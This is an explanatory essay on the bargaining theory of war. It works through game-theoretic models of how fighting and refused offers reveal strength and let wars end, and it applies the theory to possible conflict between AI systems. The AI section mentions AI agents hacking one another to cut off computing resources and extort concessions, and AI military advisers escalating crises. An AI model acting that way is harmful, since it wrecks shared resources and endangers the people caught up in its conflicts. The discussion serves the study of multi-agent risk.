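# How fighting reveals information and ends wars, and what this implies for conflicts between AI systems

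## Why rational parties fight and how a war can end in a settlement

The bargaining theory of war is a family of models in political science that treat war as a failure to reach a deal. Two parties want the same thing, say a province or control of a government, and they can divide it by agreement or fight over it. Fighting takes lives and money, and often destroys part of the prize. In several of these models, each side also learns from the fighting how strong the other is and how much it will endure, and they settle once both have learned enough. Writers on advanced AI have borrowed the theory to ask whether AI systems with different goals might fight, and whether they could learn the same things with less loss.

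*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes the approach to explaining war that the bargaining theory displaced. Scholars used to look for what the attacker wanted, and if victory was worth more to it than the losses from fighting, they considered the war explained. In the bargaining theory, a conflict of interest is necessary for war but doesn't fully explain it. An explanation must also show why the two sides didn't settle without fighting. If one side will clearly win, the other could give way at the start and spare them both the losses. If the two armies would fight to a standstill, the sides could agree on the line beforehand.

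### The bargaining range

However a war turns out, both sides would have done better to reach the same result without fighting, and they know this before they start. So what stops them from agreeing? Political scientists call this the inefficiency puzzle, and its standard statement is in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995).

A small example shows why a deal should exist. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the winner takes all of it, and side A would win a war with probability 0.6. Fighting leaves each side 10 worse off, whoever wins. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, so B would rather fight than let A have more than 70. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both sides. This is the bargaining range, and its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting.

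In Fearon's notation, the prize has size 1, A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both sides prefer a settlement to war if A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Costs are measured relative to how much each side values the prize, so a side that cares a great deal about it has a low *c* even if it expects heavy losses. The theory calls a low *c* high resolve. If A becomes stronger, the range shifts in its favor but doesn't close. For example, if A's chance of winning were 0.9 and war cost each side 0.1, the range would run from 0.8 to 1.

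Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. Both sides must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if neither knows it. Neither side may prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a certain half of it. The prize must also be divisible. Fearon points out that when a prize seems indivisible, such as a throne or a holy place, states can usually add money or concessions on other matters, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid wars among themselves.

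### Why the two sides may see no deal

If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 but B puts A's chance at 0.4, no division satisfies both. A expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from war and will accept nothing less. B expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, so it will concede at most 50.

Because war would cost the two sides 20 between them, their estimates of A's chance of winning can differ by almost 20 percentage points and still leave a deal that both would accept. If A put its chance at 0.65 and B put A's chance at 0.55, A would want at least 55 and B would concede up to 65. Both would accept any deal in that range, though the range is narrower than it would be if they agreed on the odds.

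Fearon explains such different estimates by following the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that rational people with the same information should reach the same probability. If two rational parties disagree, at least one must have private information, meaning it knows something about its own strength or costs that the other side does not. Two competent general staffs might also read the same evidence differently because war is complicated. Fearon finds this entirely plausible, but he counts it as a different kind of explanation because it rests on the limits of people's reasoning.

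Private information can also lead to war when both sides agree on their chances of winning. Suppose both put A's chance at 0.6, but A does not know whether war would cost B 10 or 30. To avoid a fight, B would concede up to 70 if its cost is 10 and up to 90 if its cost is 30. A can ask for 70 and be sure of peace. If A asks for 90, B accepts if its cost is 30 but fights if its cost is 10, which leaves A with 50. Asking for 90 gives A more on average if A thinks the higher cost is more likely than not. A rational A will then risk a war that it could have avoided if it had known B's cost.

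B can't solve this problem just by telling A how strong it is, because B gains by overstating its strength and A knows it. If A softened its demand whenever B claimed to be tough, every type of B would make the claim and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves for his model that, unless A picks its demands at random, an announcement that doesn't directly affect payoffs changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war.

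His example is the crisis of July 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not accept threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Russia would have sent the same one if it had been bluffing.

Sometimes a state can't prove its strength without revealing secrets it needs to win. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even, provided that Japan attacked at once. He had better intelligence than the Russians and knew better what his own army could do. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, which Russia rejected. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply told them that its army was good. Explaining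 the plan of attack might have been more convincing, but it would have ruined the plan.

A side can convince an opponent who doubts its words by signalling, which means taking an action so risky or burdensome that a weaker or less resolved side would not take it. Mobilising troops or fighting a limited military engagement can work as a signal, but Fearon notes that such steps often work because they create a real danger of war.

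### Deals that neither side can trust

The other main explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause war even without private information. A side cannot credibly promise to keep a deal that both would prefer to war. Fearon's example is two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can therefore rely on an agreement to leave each other alone.

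Among states, the usual case is a shift in power. In the earlier example, suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 this year to 0.9 next year. B might accept a permanent 60–40 split, but next year A will be able to demand the whole prize, and B will do no better by fighting than by handing it over. A can promise not to press its advantage, but nothing will hold it to that promise, so B may prefer to fight now, while its chances are better. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it would have to accept later, not necessarily an attack.

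Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are also commitment problems. Clifton gives an example in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on AI systems with broad, human-like abilities. Two countries that both want a holy site could toss a coin for it, which would be far less destructive than a war. But the loser would then have no reason to hand over the site unless something bound it to do so, and better information about the other side's army would not help.

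### War as a lottery and war as a process

The example so far has treated war as a costly lottery, a single event that ends all bargaining. The parties fail to agree, one side wins by chance, and the winner takes everything. This model is good enough for studying why wars start, which was Fearon's question, but it is of little use for studying why they stop. The parties cannot end the war partway through, its length is whatever the modeller assumes, and no terms are left to negotiate.

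Nearly all real wars, however, end because the states agree to stop, not because one of them can no longer fight, as Wagner (2000) observed in *Bargaining and War*. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) makes the same criticism of theories limited to victory and defeat. Wagner also objects to treating the lottery as shorthand for what each side expects, before the war, from the fighting and the eventual settlement. In a passage preserved in Wikisum's *Wagner*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, he argues that a lottery read this way contains no information, because it leaves out what the expectations are based on.

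The alternative is to model war as a costly series of battles, between which either side can make or accept an offer. The war ends when both sides prefer some division to fighting on and agree to it. The modeller then has to explain what changed during the war to make that agreement possible.

In the running example, A initially put its chance of winning at 0.8, while B put A's chance at 0.4. Suppose the first campaign goes worse than A expected but better for A than B expected, so A lowers its estimate to 0.68 and B raises its estimate to 0.52. The theory calls this convergence. If the rest of the war would still cost each side 10, A wants at least 58 and B will concede up to 62, so a settlement is now possible even though their forecasts still differ by 16 points. Wagner compared limited fighting to "an experiment that allows states to test competing hypotheses" about how a war to the finish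 would go. Process models can also explain fighting without learning, and Slantchev builds one in which states fight even though they are fully informed.

The idea is much older than the mathematics. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, held that a war can end before either side is overthrown because the side with the worse prospects may give way earlier. How much each side will sacrifice, and for how long, depends on the value of its political aim. In 1966 the economist Thomas Schelling described war as a bargaining process, though a "dirty, extortionate, and often quite reluctant" one. The historian Geoffrey Blainey came closest to the informational account. In *The Causes of War*, he called war "a dispute about measurements" of power, with peace following once the combatants roughly agree on their relative strength (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1973).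 But Blainey attributed the initial disagreement to national moods and wishful thinking, so his theory explains how fighting corrects irrational hopes more than why rational parties fight.

Wittman (1979) argues in *How a War Ends* that a war continues unless both sides believe a settlement would leave them better off. Reducing hostilities may therefore make a settlement less likely and prolong the war. The running example illustrates one way this could happen. If fighting cost each side only 2 instead of 10, the bargaining range would shrink to between 58 and 62, even if both sides agreed on the odds. A disagreement of five percentage points would then be enough to leave no settlement that both would accept.

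### What counts as conflict between AI systems

Clifton defines costly conflict between AI systems in almost the same way, as an interaction that ends in one outcome when all the agents involved would have preferred another that was available. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent test for agents whose interests partly overlap and partly clash. The definition includes conflicts without weapons. For example, AI agents might draw on a shared resource, such as a communication network, until it is useless to all of them. Or one agent might hack another and cut off its computing resources to extort concessions, leaving both worse off. In the most alarming case the paper discusses, AI systems that recommend or make military decisions for opposing forces could escalate a crisis quickly and without anyone intending it.

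Whether a conflict counts as costly depends on the agents' own preferences. An agent that takes satisfaction in its rival's losses will see itself as losing less from a war, which narrows the bargaining range just as any other reduction in its losses would. In the extreme case, there is no deal that both agents prefer to war. Their fight would then not be a costly conflict in Clifton's sense, however much it harmed people.

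Clifton argues that private information and commitment problems can lead any agents that maximise expected utility, whether states or machines, into costly conflict. He adds a further cause, incompatible commitments. Suppose that in the first version of the example, where the range is 50 to 70, A has bound itself in advance to accept no less than 65 and B to concede no more than 55. Each guessed wrong about what the other would commit to, so they fight, even though both know the odds and can keep their word. The same ability to make firm promises that would solve the gunslingers' problem makes this failure possible.

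All the evidence on wars between autonomous AI systems is indirect, because nobody has observed one. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that AI systems did not yet have large numbers of interactions in which their interests partly clashed. Researchers have to reason from theorems about idealised bargainers, the record of human wars, and experiments in which language models play games. Hammond and colleagues describe one such experiment from 2024, called GovSim, in which groups of language-model agents fished a shared lake, grazed a common pasture or managed industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, and managing a shared resource is very different from fighting a war.

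## What battle results reveal

In the earlier example, a single campaign brought the two sides' forecasts close enough for a settlement. A rational side should revise its forecast more when a battle provides stronger evidence.

Slantchev's *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003) reports that Wagner thought fighting is in some ways better evidence than anything an opponent does in negotiations. A weak side can refuse an offer or make a huge demand just as a strong side can, but it can't easily fake a victory. It can hide its reserves and avoid battles it expects to lose, but if it keeps fighting, it will lose more often than a strong army would, and the enemy will notice. According to the Wikisum notes, the sides in Wagner's model may be unsure who would win a fight to the finish, how soon it would end and what each period of fighting would cost. Battles can be evidence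 about all three.

### Counting battles

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that A wins 60% of its battles against B or only 40%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, gives the effect of each result. A victory for A is 1.5 times as likely if A is the stronger side (0.6 divided by 0.4), so each victory multiplies the odds that A is stronger by 1.5, and each defeat divides them by 1.5. After one victory the odds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If A then loses a battle, the odds return to even.

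Only the net lead matters, so eight victories and no defeats are exactly as convincing as 50 victories and 42 defeats. An observer who wants odds of 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, needs a lead of eight, which gives odds of nearly 26 to 1. A lead of seven gives only 17 to 1.

On average, it takes about 37 battles for one side to build a lead of eight, because most victories and defeats cancel out. The stronger side wins 60% of battles and loses 40%, so its lead grows by an average of only 0.2 per battle. About one time in 27, the weaker side reaches a lead of eight first and the observer draws the wrong conclusion. Counting those cases as a lead of minus eight, the stronger side's average lead when the count stops is 7.4, and 7.4 divided by 0.2 is 37.

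The count depends heavily on how different the two possibilities are:

| A's possible win rates | Each victory multiplies the odds by | Lead needed for 19 to 1 | Average number of battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 60% or 40% | 1.5 | 8 | 37 |
| 55% or 45% | 1.22 | 15 | 136 |

Five battles are enough to recognise a very lopsided contest. Few wars contain the 136 separate battles needed to tell which of two nearly equal armies is slightly better, so such armies might never find out from fighting alone.

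### War as a random walk

Slantchev models a war as a series of battles like these. The two sides fight over a fixed number of military objectives, say ten forts in a row. A gains a fort each time it wins a battle and gives one up each time it loses. The war ends when A holds all ten or none, and the winner takes the whole prize. The number of forts A holds rises and falls by chance, a process mathematicians call a random walk.

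A small advantage in each battle becomes a large one over the war. If A starts with five of the ten forts and wins 60% of battles, its chance of winning the war is 88%, compared with 12% if it wins 40% of battles. But position matters as well as strength. If A already holds nine forts, it has a 66% chance of winning the war even if it wins only 40% of battles. Slantchev gives the example of Czechoslovakia, which surrendered the Sudetenland and its impressive fortifications to Germany in 1938. This brought Germany closer to a military victory, even if its chance of winning any particular battle hadn't changed.

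In this ten-fort war, neither side can get more than five victories ahead before the other collapses. For an observer who started at even odds, a lead of five raises the odds that the leading army is better to only 7.6 to 1. If the observer wanted odds of 19 to 1, they would still be unsure which army was better after one had won outright. If wars end before a collapse because the sides have learned enough, the sides must be learning from something besides the number of victories.

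In Slantchev's model, the two sides, A and B, also learn from bargaining. A proposes a division of the prize, and if B accepts, the war ends. If B refuses, they fight one battle and B makes the next proposal. Each round of fighting reduces what both sides receive in that round. Both also care somewhat less about the future, so a settlement next round is worth less to them than the same settlement now.

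At every position, what the two sides can expect from fighting to the finish adds up to less than the whole prize, so there is always a bargaining range, even when one side is a single fort from defeat. Slantchev proves (his Proposition 1) that if both sides know how often A wins battles, B accepts A's first offer and nobody fights. The offer gives B exactly what it could expect from refusing, fighting one battle and making its own proposal. The proof assumes that each side's behaviour depends only on the current military position and that neither makes threats it wouldn't carry out. Fully informed states can fight in *The Power to Hurt*, which uses a different model.

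So neither chance in battle nor the winner's habit of raising its demands after a victory is by itself a reason to fight. Some earlier writers saw these higher demands as an obstacle to peace. Slantchev (2002), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model*, finds that fully informed sides do raise their demands after winning, but that their wish to end a costly war always outweighs the increase. He contrasts this with a 1998 model by the political scientist Alastair Smith, in which states benefit directly from every fort they hold. Such states may prefer fighting to a deal, but only because this assumption makes war profitable.

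### Three kinds of opponent

Slantchev then supposes that B knows how often A would win battles, while A doesn't. From A's point of view B may be weak, moderate or strong. If both sides are patient enough, his Proposition 2 says they will behave as follows:

1. A makes an offer that only a weak B accepts. If B refuses, they fight a battle.
2. B makes a counteroffer. A moderate B proposes terms that A accepts. A strong B demands so much that A refuses, and they fight again.
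3. A now knows that B is strong and offers terms good enough for a strong B to accept.

The war therefore lasts at most two battles, unless one side was already so close to collapse that a battle finishes it.

A starts with a low offer because its most generous one would bring peace immediately but give a weak or moderate B more than it needs to settle. A weak B expects less from fighting than a strong one, so it would accept any deal a strong B would. A weak B could pretend to be moderate by refusing the low offer, but it would then have to fight a battle it would probably lose, and A's offer is just large enough to make the bluff not worth trying.

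A strong B could have peace immediately by asking for the terms a moderate B would get. It holds out because A will offer more once it is convinced of B's strength, and B will enjoy the better terms for as long as the settlement lasts. If B cared little about the future, it would take the quicker and worse deal. In this model, concern for the future makes the parties more willing to fight, whereas political scientists usually expect it to help cooperation, since parties behave better when they expect to deal with each other again. Slantchev suggests that stable governments may therefore be harder to settle with than governments that expect to fall soon.

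### Why a refusal can be better evidence than a battle

A numerical example shows how A learns from offers and battles together. Suppose A would win 70% of battles against a weak B, 50% against a moderate one and 30% against a strong one, and begins by thinking all three equally likely. If B follows the pattern above and A happens to win the first battle, A's beliefs change like this:

| What has happened | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
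|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first offer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| B refuses the offer | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| A wins the battle | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| B makes an unacceptable demand | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If A had seen only the battle, it would have put the chance that B was weak at 47% and the chance that B was strong at 20%. Battles alone could never have brought any of these probabilities to zero, because even a weak army occasionally wins several times in a row. B's refusal rules out the weak type immediately, and its demand then rules out the moderate one.

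A also gets contradictory evidence in this example, because B refuses the offer, which suggests that it is strong, but then loses the battle, which suggests that it isn't. A now thinks B is less likely to be strong and more likely to be moderate. It still rules out a weak B, which would have accepted the offer. A then asks for better terms than it would have after losing.

At certain levels of patience, a strong B settles after winning the battle but fights on after losing it. If B loses, A is more inclined to take it for a moderate opponent, so B can't get good terms without another demonstration of its strength. Slantchev thinks this helps explain why armies often try to gain ground just before negotiations, and why strong states may refuse to talk while the enemy is ahead.

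He concludes from results like these that combat may reveal less than "the willingness of opponents to engage in it", and he thinks Wagner overstated the value of battles. But in Slantchev's model, the offers are informative only because refusing one means fighting a battle. If B could refuse without fighting, a weak B would refuse as readily as a strong one and A would learn nothing. A learns from a refusal that B would rather bear the expected losses of a battle than accept the deal on the table.

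Slantchev's conclusion also depends on a rule that real enemies don't follow. In his model, whoever refuses an offer must fight and then make a counteroffer, and he acknowledges that this speeds up learning. Fearon points out in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that in real wars, months or years can pass without a serious offer from either side. In Fearon's model of a civil war, a government may be unable to sort weak rebels from strong ones by making offers. It then makes proposals that no rebels would accept and waits to see whether the rebels survive. The fighting reveals the rebels' strength, as offers reveal an enemy's strength in Slantchev's model. Slantchev sees the lack of serious offers in real wars partly as evidence for his view, because governments that know how much an offer can reveal have good reason to put off talks.

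Slantchev rules out many other possible equilibria by assuming that if B does something unexpected, A concludes that B is one of the types that could profit from doing it. He also establishes one step of the argument by numerical computation instead of algebra. The exact sequence of offers is therefore specific to this model, but weaker opponents also settle earlier and on worse terms in models with different rules, including Powell's screening model.

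### Why greater uncertainty means a longer war

Slantchev measures A's uncertainty by how much B's possible types differ in strength. When they differ a lot, A gains a lot by finding out which type it faces, and a strong B gains a lot by proving that it is strong, so both are willing to accept the losses from a battle or two. When the types are nearly equal, A can treat them alike without losing much, and the sides settle immediately or after a single round.

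A strong B holds out only if the gap in strength between it and a moderate B exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher if a round of fighting does the two sides more harm, and lower if they are more patient or if one battle would change the final terms a lot. It is also higher if A already suspects that B is strong, because B then has less left to prove.

This is compatible with the battle count, in which an observer needed only 5 battles to distinguish win rates of 80% and 20% but 37 to distinguish 60% and 40%. That observer had to reach 95% confidence, however many battles that took, whereas Slantchev's A fights for information only when it is worth the losses. Two possible opponents of nearly equal strength are hard to tell apart, but A has little reason to try. Wars in his model have at most two battles, so a "longer" war means one or two battles instead of none. He expects that adding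 more types of opponent would add more rounds, because A would have more opponents to tell apart.

Early results can also lengthen or shorten a war. If A wins its first few battles against a strong opponent, it becomes too optimistic and improves its offers too slowly. Early defeats make A improve its offers faster, which shortens the war.

When A doesn't know B's strength, A does worse, and so does a strong B, which has to fight to prove itself. A weak B does better, because A concedes extra to keep it from pretending to be moderate. Slantchev infers that strong states should want to make their strength visible, while weaker ones should prefer to hide theirs.

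### The principle of convergence

Slantchev's general conclusion, which he calls the principle of convergence, is that fighting stops being useful once "it loses its informational content". This happens when both sides agree on how likely each outcome is and nothing they could still learn would be worth another battle. They don't have to agree on who will win. Slantchev explained in a 2003 talk that this is a weaker requirement than the "clear military trend" some analysts thought necessary for peace.

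Suppose both sides in the earlier example come to believe that A has a 60% chance of winning. They can then settle on any division that gives A between 50 and 70, even though B still has a good chance of victory. A clear military trend is the special case in which the shared estimate is close to 0% or 100%.

A stalemate is a good test of whether peace needs a predicted winner. If A and B each win half their battles and hold five forts, each has a 50% chance of final victory. According to the principle of convergence, they can settle as soon as both recognise the deadlock, without waiting for one side to pull ahead. They also have an extra reason to settle, because a fight to the finish from this position would take 25 battles on average, compared with 19 if one side won 60% of them. The expected cost of continuing is therefore higher, which widens the bargaining range.

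The Korean War fits this account only in part. By the summer of 1951 the front had settled near the 38th parallel, where the war had started, and armistice talks began that July. The armistice left neither side victorious, as the principle allows. But the two sides didn't sign it until July 1953, after two more years of fighting along a line that moved very little. For much of that time the main dispute was whether prisoners of war could refuse to go home. The two sides probably didn't need two years of such fighting to learn how evenly matched their armies were. In Slantchev's model, strength is the only thing in doubt, so the model can't explain the delay. Perhaps each side was still testing the other's resolve, or perhaps the obstacle wasn't a lack of information.

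In Slantchev's model, a state can rationally start a war that it knows it would lose in the end, if the enemy overestimates its strength. It fights briefly, the enemy raises its offer to avoid a long war, and the state accepts. In the three-type version, a moderate B does this by fighting one battle and then settling before A can be sure that it isn't strong. Blainey thought that a war needs two sides that both expect to win. A war of this kind still starts because one side is misinformed, but neither side has to be too hopeful about winning.

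### Two other models of learning from battle

Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner published another model of fighting and bargaining, *A Bargaining Model of War and Peace*, in 2002. As Slantchev describes it, each battle uses up some of the sides' limited resources, and a side whose resources fall below a certain level is defeated. The attacker is unsure how strong the defender is, and war can begin when it underestimates the defender, which then fights to show that it needn't concede so much. War can also begin this way in Slantchev's model, but there both sides make offers. In Filson and Werner's, only the attacker does, so the defender can accept or reject an offer but can't signal its strength by proposing terms. In the case they solve, resources are so scarce that there can be only two battles. They also assume just two types of defender, which matters most for the comparison. There is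 no moderate type that could fight briefly and be mistaken for a strong one, so Slantchev's explanation of why a weaker state might start a losing war doesn't apply.

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, also combine bargaining with a random walk, but their two sides disagree because each starts with its own belief about how the war will go, and neither changes its mind on hearing what the other thinks. Battle results bring these beliefs closer together until the sides can settle. Smith and Stam find that a dispute is less likely to turn violent if the two sides' previous war was long. If they do fight again, the new war tends to be shorter the longer and costlier the last one was. This makes sense if the first war already removed most of the disagreement. Slantchev objects that the players in an earlier version of the model learn only from battles and ignore what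 the opponent's bargaining behaviour reveals.

### Can two sides read the same battle differently?

Smith and Stam's assumption conflicts with the principle Fearon took from Harsanyi, that rational parties disagree only if their information differs. Game theorists call this principle common priors, because both sides start from the same probabilities. In *The Common Priors Assumption*, Fey and Ramsay (2005) argue that dropping it leaves the real question unanswered. They think that explaining a war by saying the two sides began with different beliefs is much like saying that nations fight because they like to.

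Smith and Stam had wanted to allow for sides that see the same event and still disagree. Fey and Ramsay show that this can happen with common priors too. In one of their examples, six scenarios are equally likely, and A would win a war in scenarios 1 and 2. Scenario 2 is the true one. A has narrowed the possibilities to 2, 5 and 6, and B to 2, 3 and 5, so both put A's chance of winning at one in three. Then both learn that scenario 3 is false. A had already ruled it out, so its estimate stays the same. B is left with scenarios 2 and 5 and raises its estimate to one in two, so the two sides now disagree.

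So even perfectly rational enemies' estimates can move further apart after a battle. Fey and Ramsay add that if there are finitely many scenarios and the sides keep learning, their estimates will eventually converge. They also point out that assuming common priors limits explanations of war more than it may seem to. If both sides openly knew that one of them was bound to lose and that a better deal was available, rational parties with common priors wouldn't fight. A war caused by private information therefore requires each side to remain unsure of what the other knows. Smith and Stam (2006) replied that assuming different starting beliefs is still useful for studying how rational parties who disagree can settle during a war.

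The most common objection to treating battles as evidence stems from the same problem: their results are hard to interpret. Commanders receive late and mistaken reports, and historians still argue about why particular battles went as they did. Slantchev raises this "fog of war" objection against Wagner, noting that observers have given wildly different estimates of how well armies were fighting.

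Random mistakes slow learning down, but the evidence still points the right way in the long run. Suppose the observer in the 60–40 example misidentifies the winner of one battle in five. A's reported win rate is then either 56% or 44%, and reaching odds of 19 to 1 takes about 99 battles instead of 37. A general who blames every defeat on the weather is a harder problem, because more battles of the same kind may not change his mind.

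Slantchev answers that the sides can also learn from how each responds to the other's offers. A can misjudge why B's army retreated, but it can hardly mistake a signed refusal of its terms, and only some types of B would have refused. This answer is convincing as long as the sides are exchanging offers. If they aren't, they can learn only from the fighting, as in Fearon's civil war.

Battle results are also harder to interpret because strength can change during a war. Slantchev keeps A's chance of winning each battle fixed, but he notes that an early setback may strengthen a country's will to fight, as it did in Britain after Dunkirk in 1940, or may not, as in France a month later. New weapons can shift the balance too. The count of 37 battles assumes that the first battle is as good a guide to current strength as the last. If one army has since doubled in size or learned new tactics, its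 early defeats are weaker evidence of how strong it is now.

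## What refused offers reveal

In Robert Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004), only one side makes offers, whereas both do in Slantchev's model. Side B would rather fight than keep its current share, so side A tries to avoid war by offering it more, without knowing how tough B is. If B keeps refusing, they fight. Each round of fighting carries some risk that one army collapses and the other side takes everything. If both armies survive, A can make a new offer.

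A starts with a low offer and raises it as the war goes on. A B that is weak, or that finds fighting very costly, accepts early, while a tougher B fights on for better terms. Political scientists call this screening. Powell shows that A screens B this way both when A is unsure of B's costs (Proposition 1) and when A is unsure of B's strength (Proposition 2).

Screening works because waiting hurts some types more than others. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and B expects A's next offer to be better by 6. If B would lose 8 by fighting another round, it should take the current offer. If it would lose only 4, it should refuse and wait. If B refuses, A can therefore infer that B probably loses little by fighting. But if B expected an improvement of 10, both types would wait and A would learn nothing, so A has to raise its offers slowly.

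A would get better terms if it could make one offer and convince B that the offer was final. B has no reason to believe this, because once B refuses, A has reason to think B is tough and will want to offer more rather than fight another round.

### What A learns when B survives

When A is unsure only about B's costs, every type of B fights equally well. A therefore learns nothing about those costs when both armies survive a battle, and can learn only from the offers B accepts or refuses. Powell finds that in this case the sides settle without fighting if A can make enough offers before the first battle.

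Uncertainty about strength is different. A weak army is more likely to collapse than a strong one, so B's survival is evidence of strength even if every type of B refuses every offer. Let a strong B have a 10% risk of collapse in each round and a weak B a 30% risk. The strong type then survives a round with probability 0.9 and the weak type with probability 0.7. In Powell's formula, the odds that B is strong after *n* rounds are:

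starting odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.7)<sup>*n*</sup>

If A initially thought the two types equally likely, three rounds bring the odds that B is strong to about 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68%. A learns slowly, since reaching odds of 19 to 1 would take 12 rounds, and even a strong B has only a 28% chance of lasting that long.

Refusals can greatly speed up A's learning. If a weak B accepted half of the offers it received and a strong B refused them all, each refusal would double the odds that B is strong, on top of the evidence from survival. Three rounds would then bring the odds to 17 to 1. In this example, as in Slantchev's model, A learns more from the offers than from the battlefield.

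### The ratchet effect

Powell assumes that once B accepts an offer, both sides keep to it for good. Fearon drops this assumption in his model of civil war, and screening by offers no longer works, because rebels who accept a modest offer show the government that they are weak, and the government can then offer less. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A tenant who readily agrees to a high rent shows the landlord that he can afford it, and may face a higher one next year.

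Suppose a region produces 100 a year. During a war, the rebels get 40 a year, the government gets 30 and the fighting destroys the other 30. The government can never defeat strong rebels, but it has a 20% chance each year of eliminating weak ones. Both sides value next year's income at 90% of this year's.

If the government knew that the rebels were strong, it would have to pay them 40 a year, because they can get that much by fighting forever. If it knew they were weak, it could keep the peace for about 14 a year, because they would probably not survive a long war. Suppose the government doesn't know which type it faces and makes an offer meant only for weak rebels. Rebels who accept get the offer for one year and 14 a year after that. Rebels who refuse must fight for a year, but if they survive, the government assumes they are strong and pays them 40 a year after that.

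To make weak rebels accept, the government would have to pay them about 199 in the first year, twice what the region produces. Even if it could borrow the money, the offer wouldn't reveal whether the rebels were weak, because strong rebels would also take it and go back to war the following year. They would do the same with any offer above 40, so no offer attracts only weak rebels. Fearon proves that this happens whenever the sides care enough about the future. In this example, they need only value next year's income at more than 56% of this year's.

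A landlord in this position would set a rent that every tenant could pay, but a government can keep fighting and make no offer that either type would accept. If it starts out 70% sure that the rebels are weak, its estimate falls to 54% after three years of fighting and 38% after six. Once the estimate is below 42%, the chance of victory no longer justifies the losses, so after six years the government offers 40 and both types accept. In about half of these wars, the government eliminates the rebels before then. When it doesn't, the peace lasts, because accepting 40 reveals nothing about the rebels' strength.

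Even a slight doubt can cause a long war in this model. A government that was certain the rebels were weak would offer 14 and never fight. If it were 99% certain, and could make offers as often as it liked, it might fight for up to 23 years before making a serious offer, though the average war would last less than five years and usually end with the rebels' collapse. But if weak rebels had only a 5% chance of collapse each year, a government that was 70% sure they were weak would offer 40 immediately, because victory would take too long to be worth pursuing.

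The ratchet effect doesn't rule out all screening. If some rebels were so weak that they were sure to collapse in their first year of fighting, the government could buy them off with 4 a year. They couldn't gain by pretending to be stronger, because they would collapse before getting a better offer.

The model assumes that the government can't promise to keep to a deal once the other side accepts it. To change that, an AI system in the government's place would have to commit to limits on its future demands, and its opponent would have to be able to verify that commitment before accepting. For human wars, Fearon suggests that third parties guarantee and enforce the settlement.

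### Deals that one side would regret

How much would such a promise help? Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, work out what a government would offer if any deal the rebels accepted were permanent. With one offer a year, their formulas give these results for the rebels in the example:

| Year | Yearly payment offered | Government's estimate that the rebels are weak | Chance that weak rebels accept |
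|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.9 | 70% | 56% |
| 2 | 27.6 | 45% | 37% |
| 3 | 32.8 | 29% | 100% |
| 4 | 40 | 0% | – |

Strong rebels refuse everything below 40. Each earlier offer is just good enough that weak rebels would do no better by fighting another year and taking the next one. But weak rebels can't always accept. If they did, a refusal would prove that the rebels were strong, the government would offer 40 next, and weak rebels would have been better off refusing.

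The promise cuts the longest possible war from six years to three, and 39% of the time the rebels accept the first offer and there is no war. But the promise has to be very strong. The government expects fighting weak rebels to the finish to be worth 75 a year, so it would rather fight them than pay them more than 25. When rebels accept 27.6 or 32.8, they reveal that they are weak, and the government regrets the offer. It makes such offers anyway because it can't otherwise find out cheaply whether the rebels are strong.

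Game theorists call this a case of interdependent values, meaning that one side's private information also changes what fighting is worth to the other side. Fearon and Jin compare it to buying a used car. The seller knows the car's condition, and a buyer whose offer is accepted may realise that he has paid too much. Uncertainty about how much the rebels would suffer from fighting doesn't create this problem, because their suffering doesn't affect the government's chance of beating them. Even a deal generous enough for the rebels who would suffer least is therefore better for the government than fighting any other rebels.

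A government that regrets a deal can go back to war, so Fearon and Jin analyse a second version of their model, in which the government decides after each acceptance whether to honor the deal or keep fighting. Weak rebels know that it wouldn't honor offers of 27.6 or 32.8, so those offers are useless for screening.

The government's next offers depend on the terms that weak rebels could get once it knew they were weak. If they could get only the minimum, about 14, the government makes no serious offers until it is ready to offer 40, as in the ratchet model. If they could get the most the government would willingly give, 25, an optimistic government begins with a few serious offers. Once these reach 25, it has no useful offers left to make, and the sides fight until it is ready to offer 40. When offers are frequent, the longest possible war in the example is about half as long in the second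 case as in the first.

Even slight uncertainty about strength can make wars last longer. In one of Fearon and Jin's examples, the government makes an offer every month and can bind itself to any deal. If only the rebels' costs are in doubt, the wars that break out last two months on average and three at most. If the rebels' chance of winning a war to the finish is also in doubt, and could be either 49% or 51%, the average war lasts 4.4 months and the longest lasts nine.

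This also corrects Fearon's earlier draft, which held that a government able to commit to accepted offers could nearly eliminate fighting by making offers quickly enough. Fearon and Jin find that the claim holds when only costs are uncertain. When strength is uncertain, it holds only if the government already thinks the rebels are fairly likely to be strong, or if strong and weak rebels are similar enough that the government would never regret a deal.

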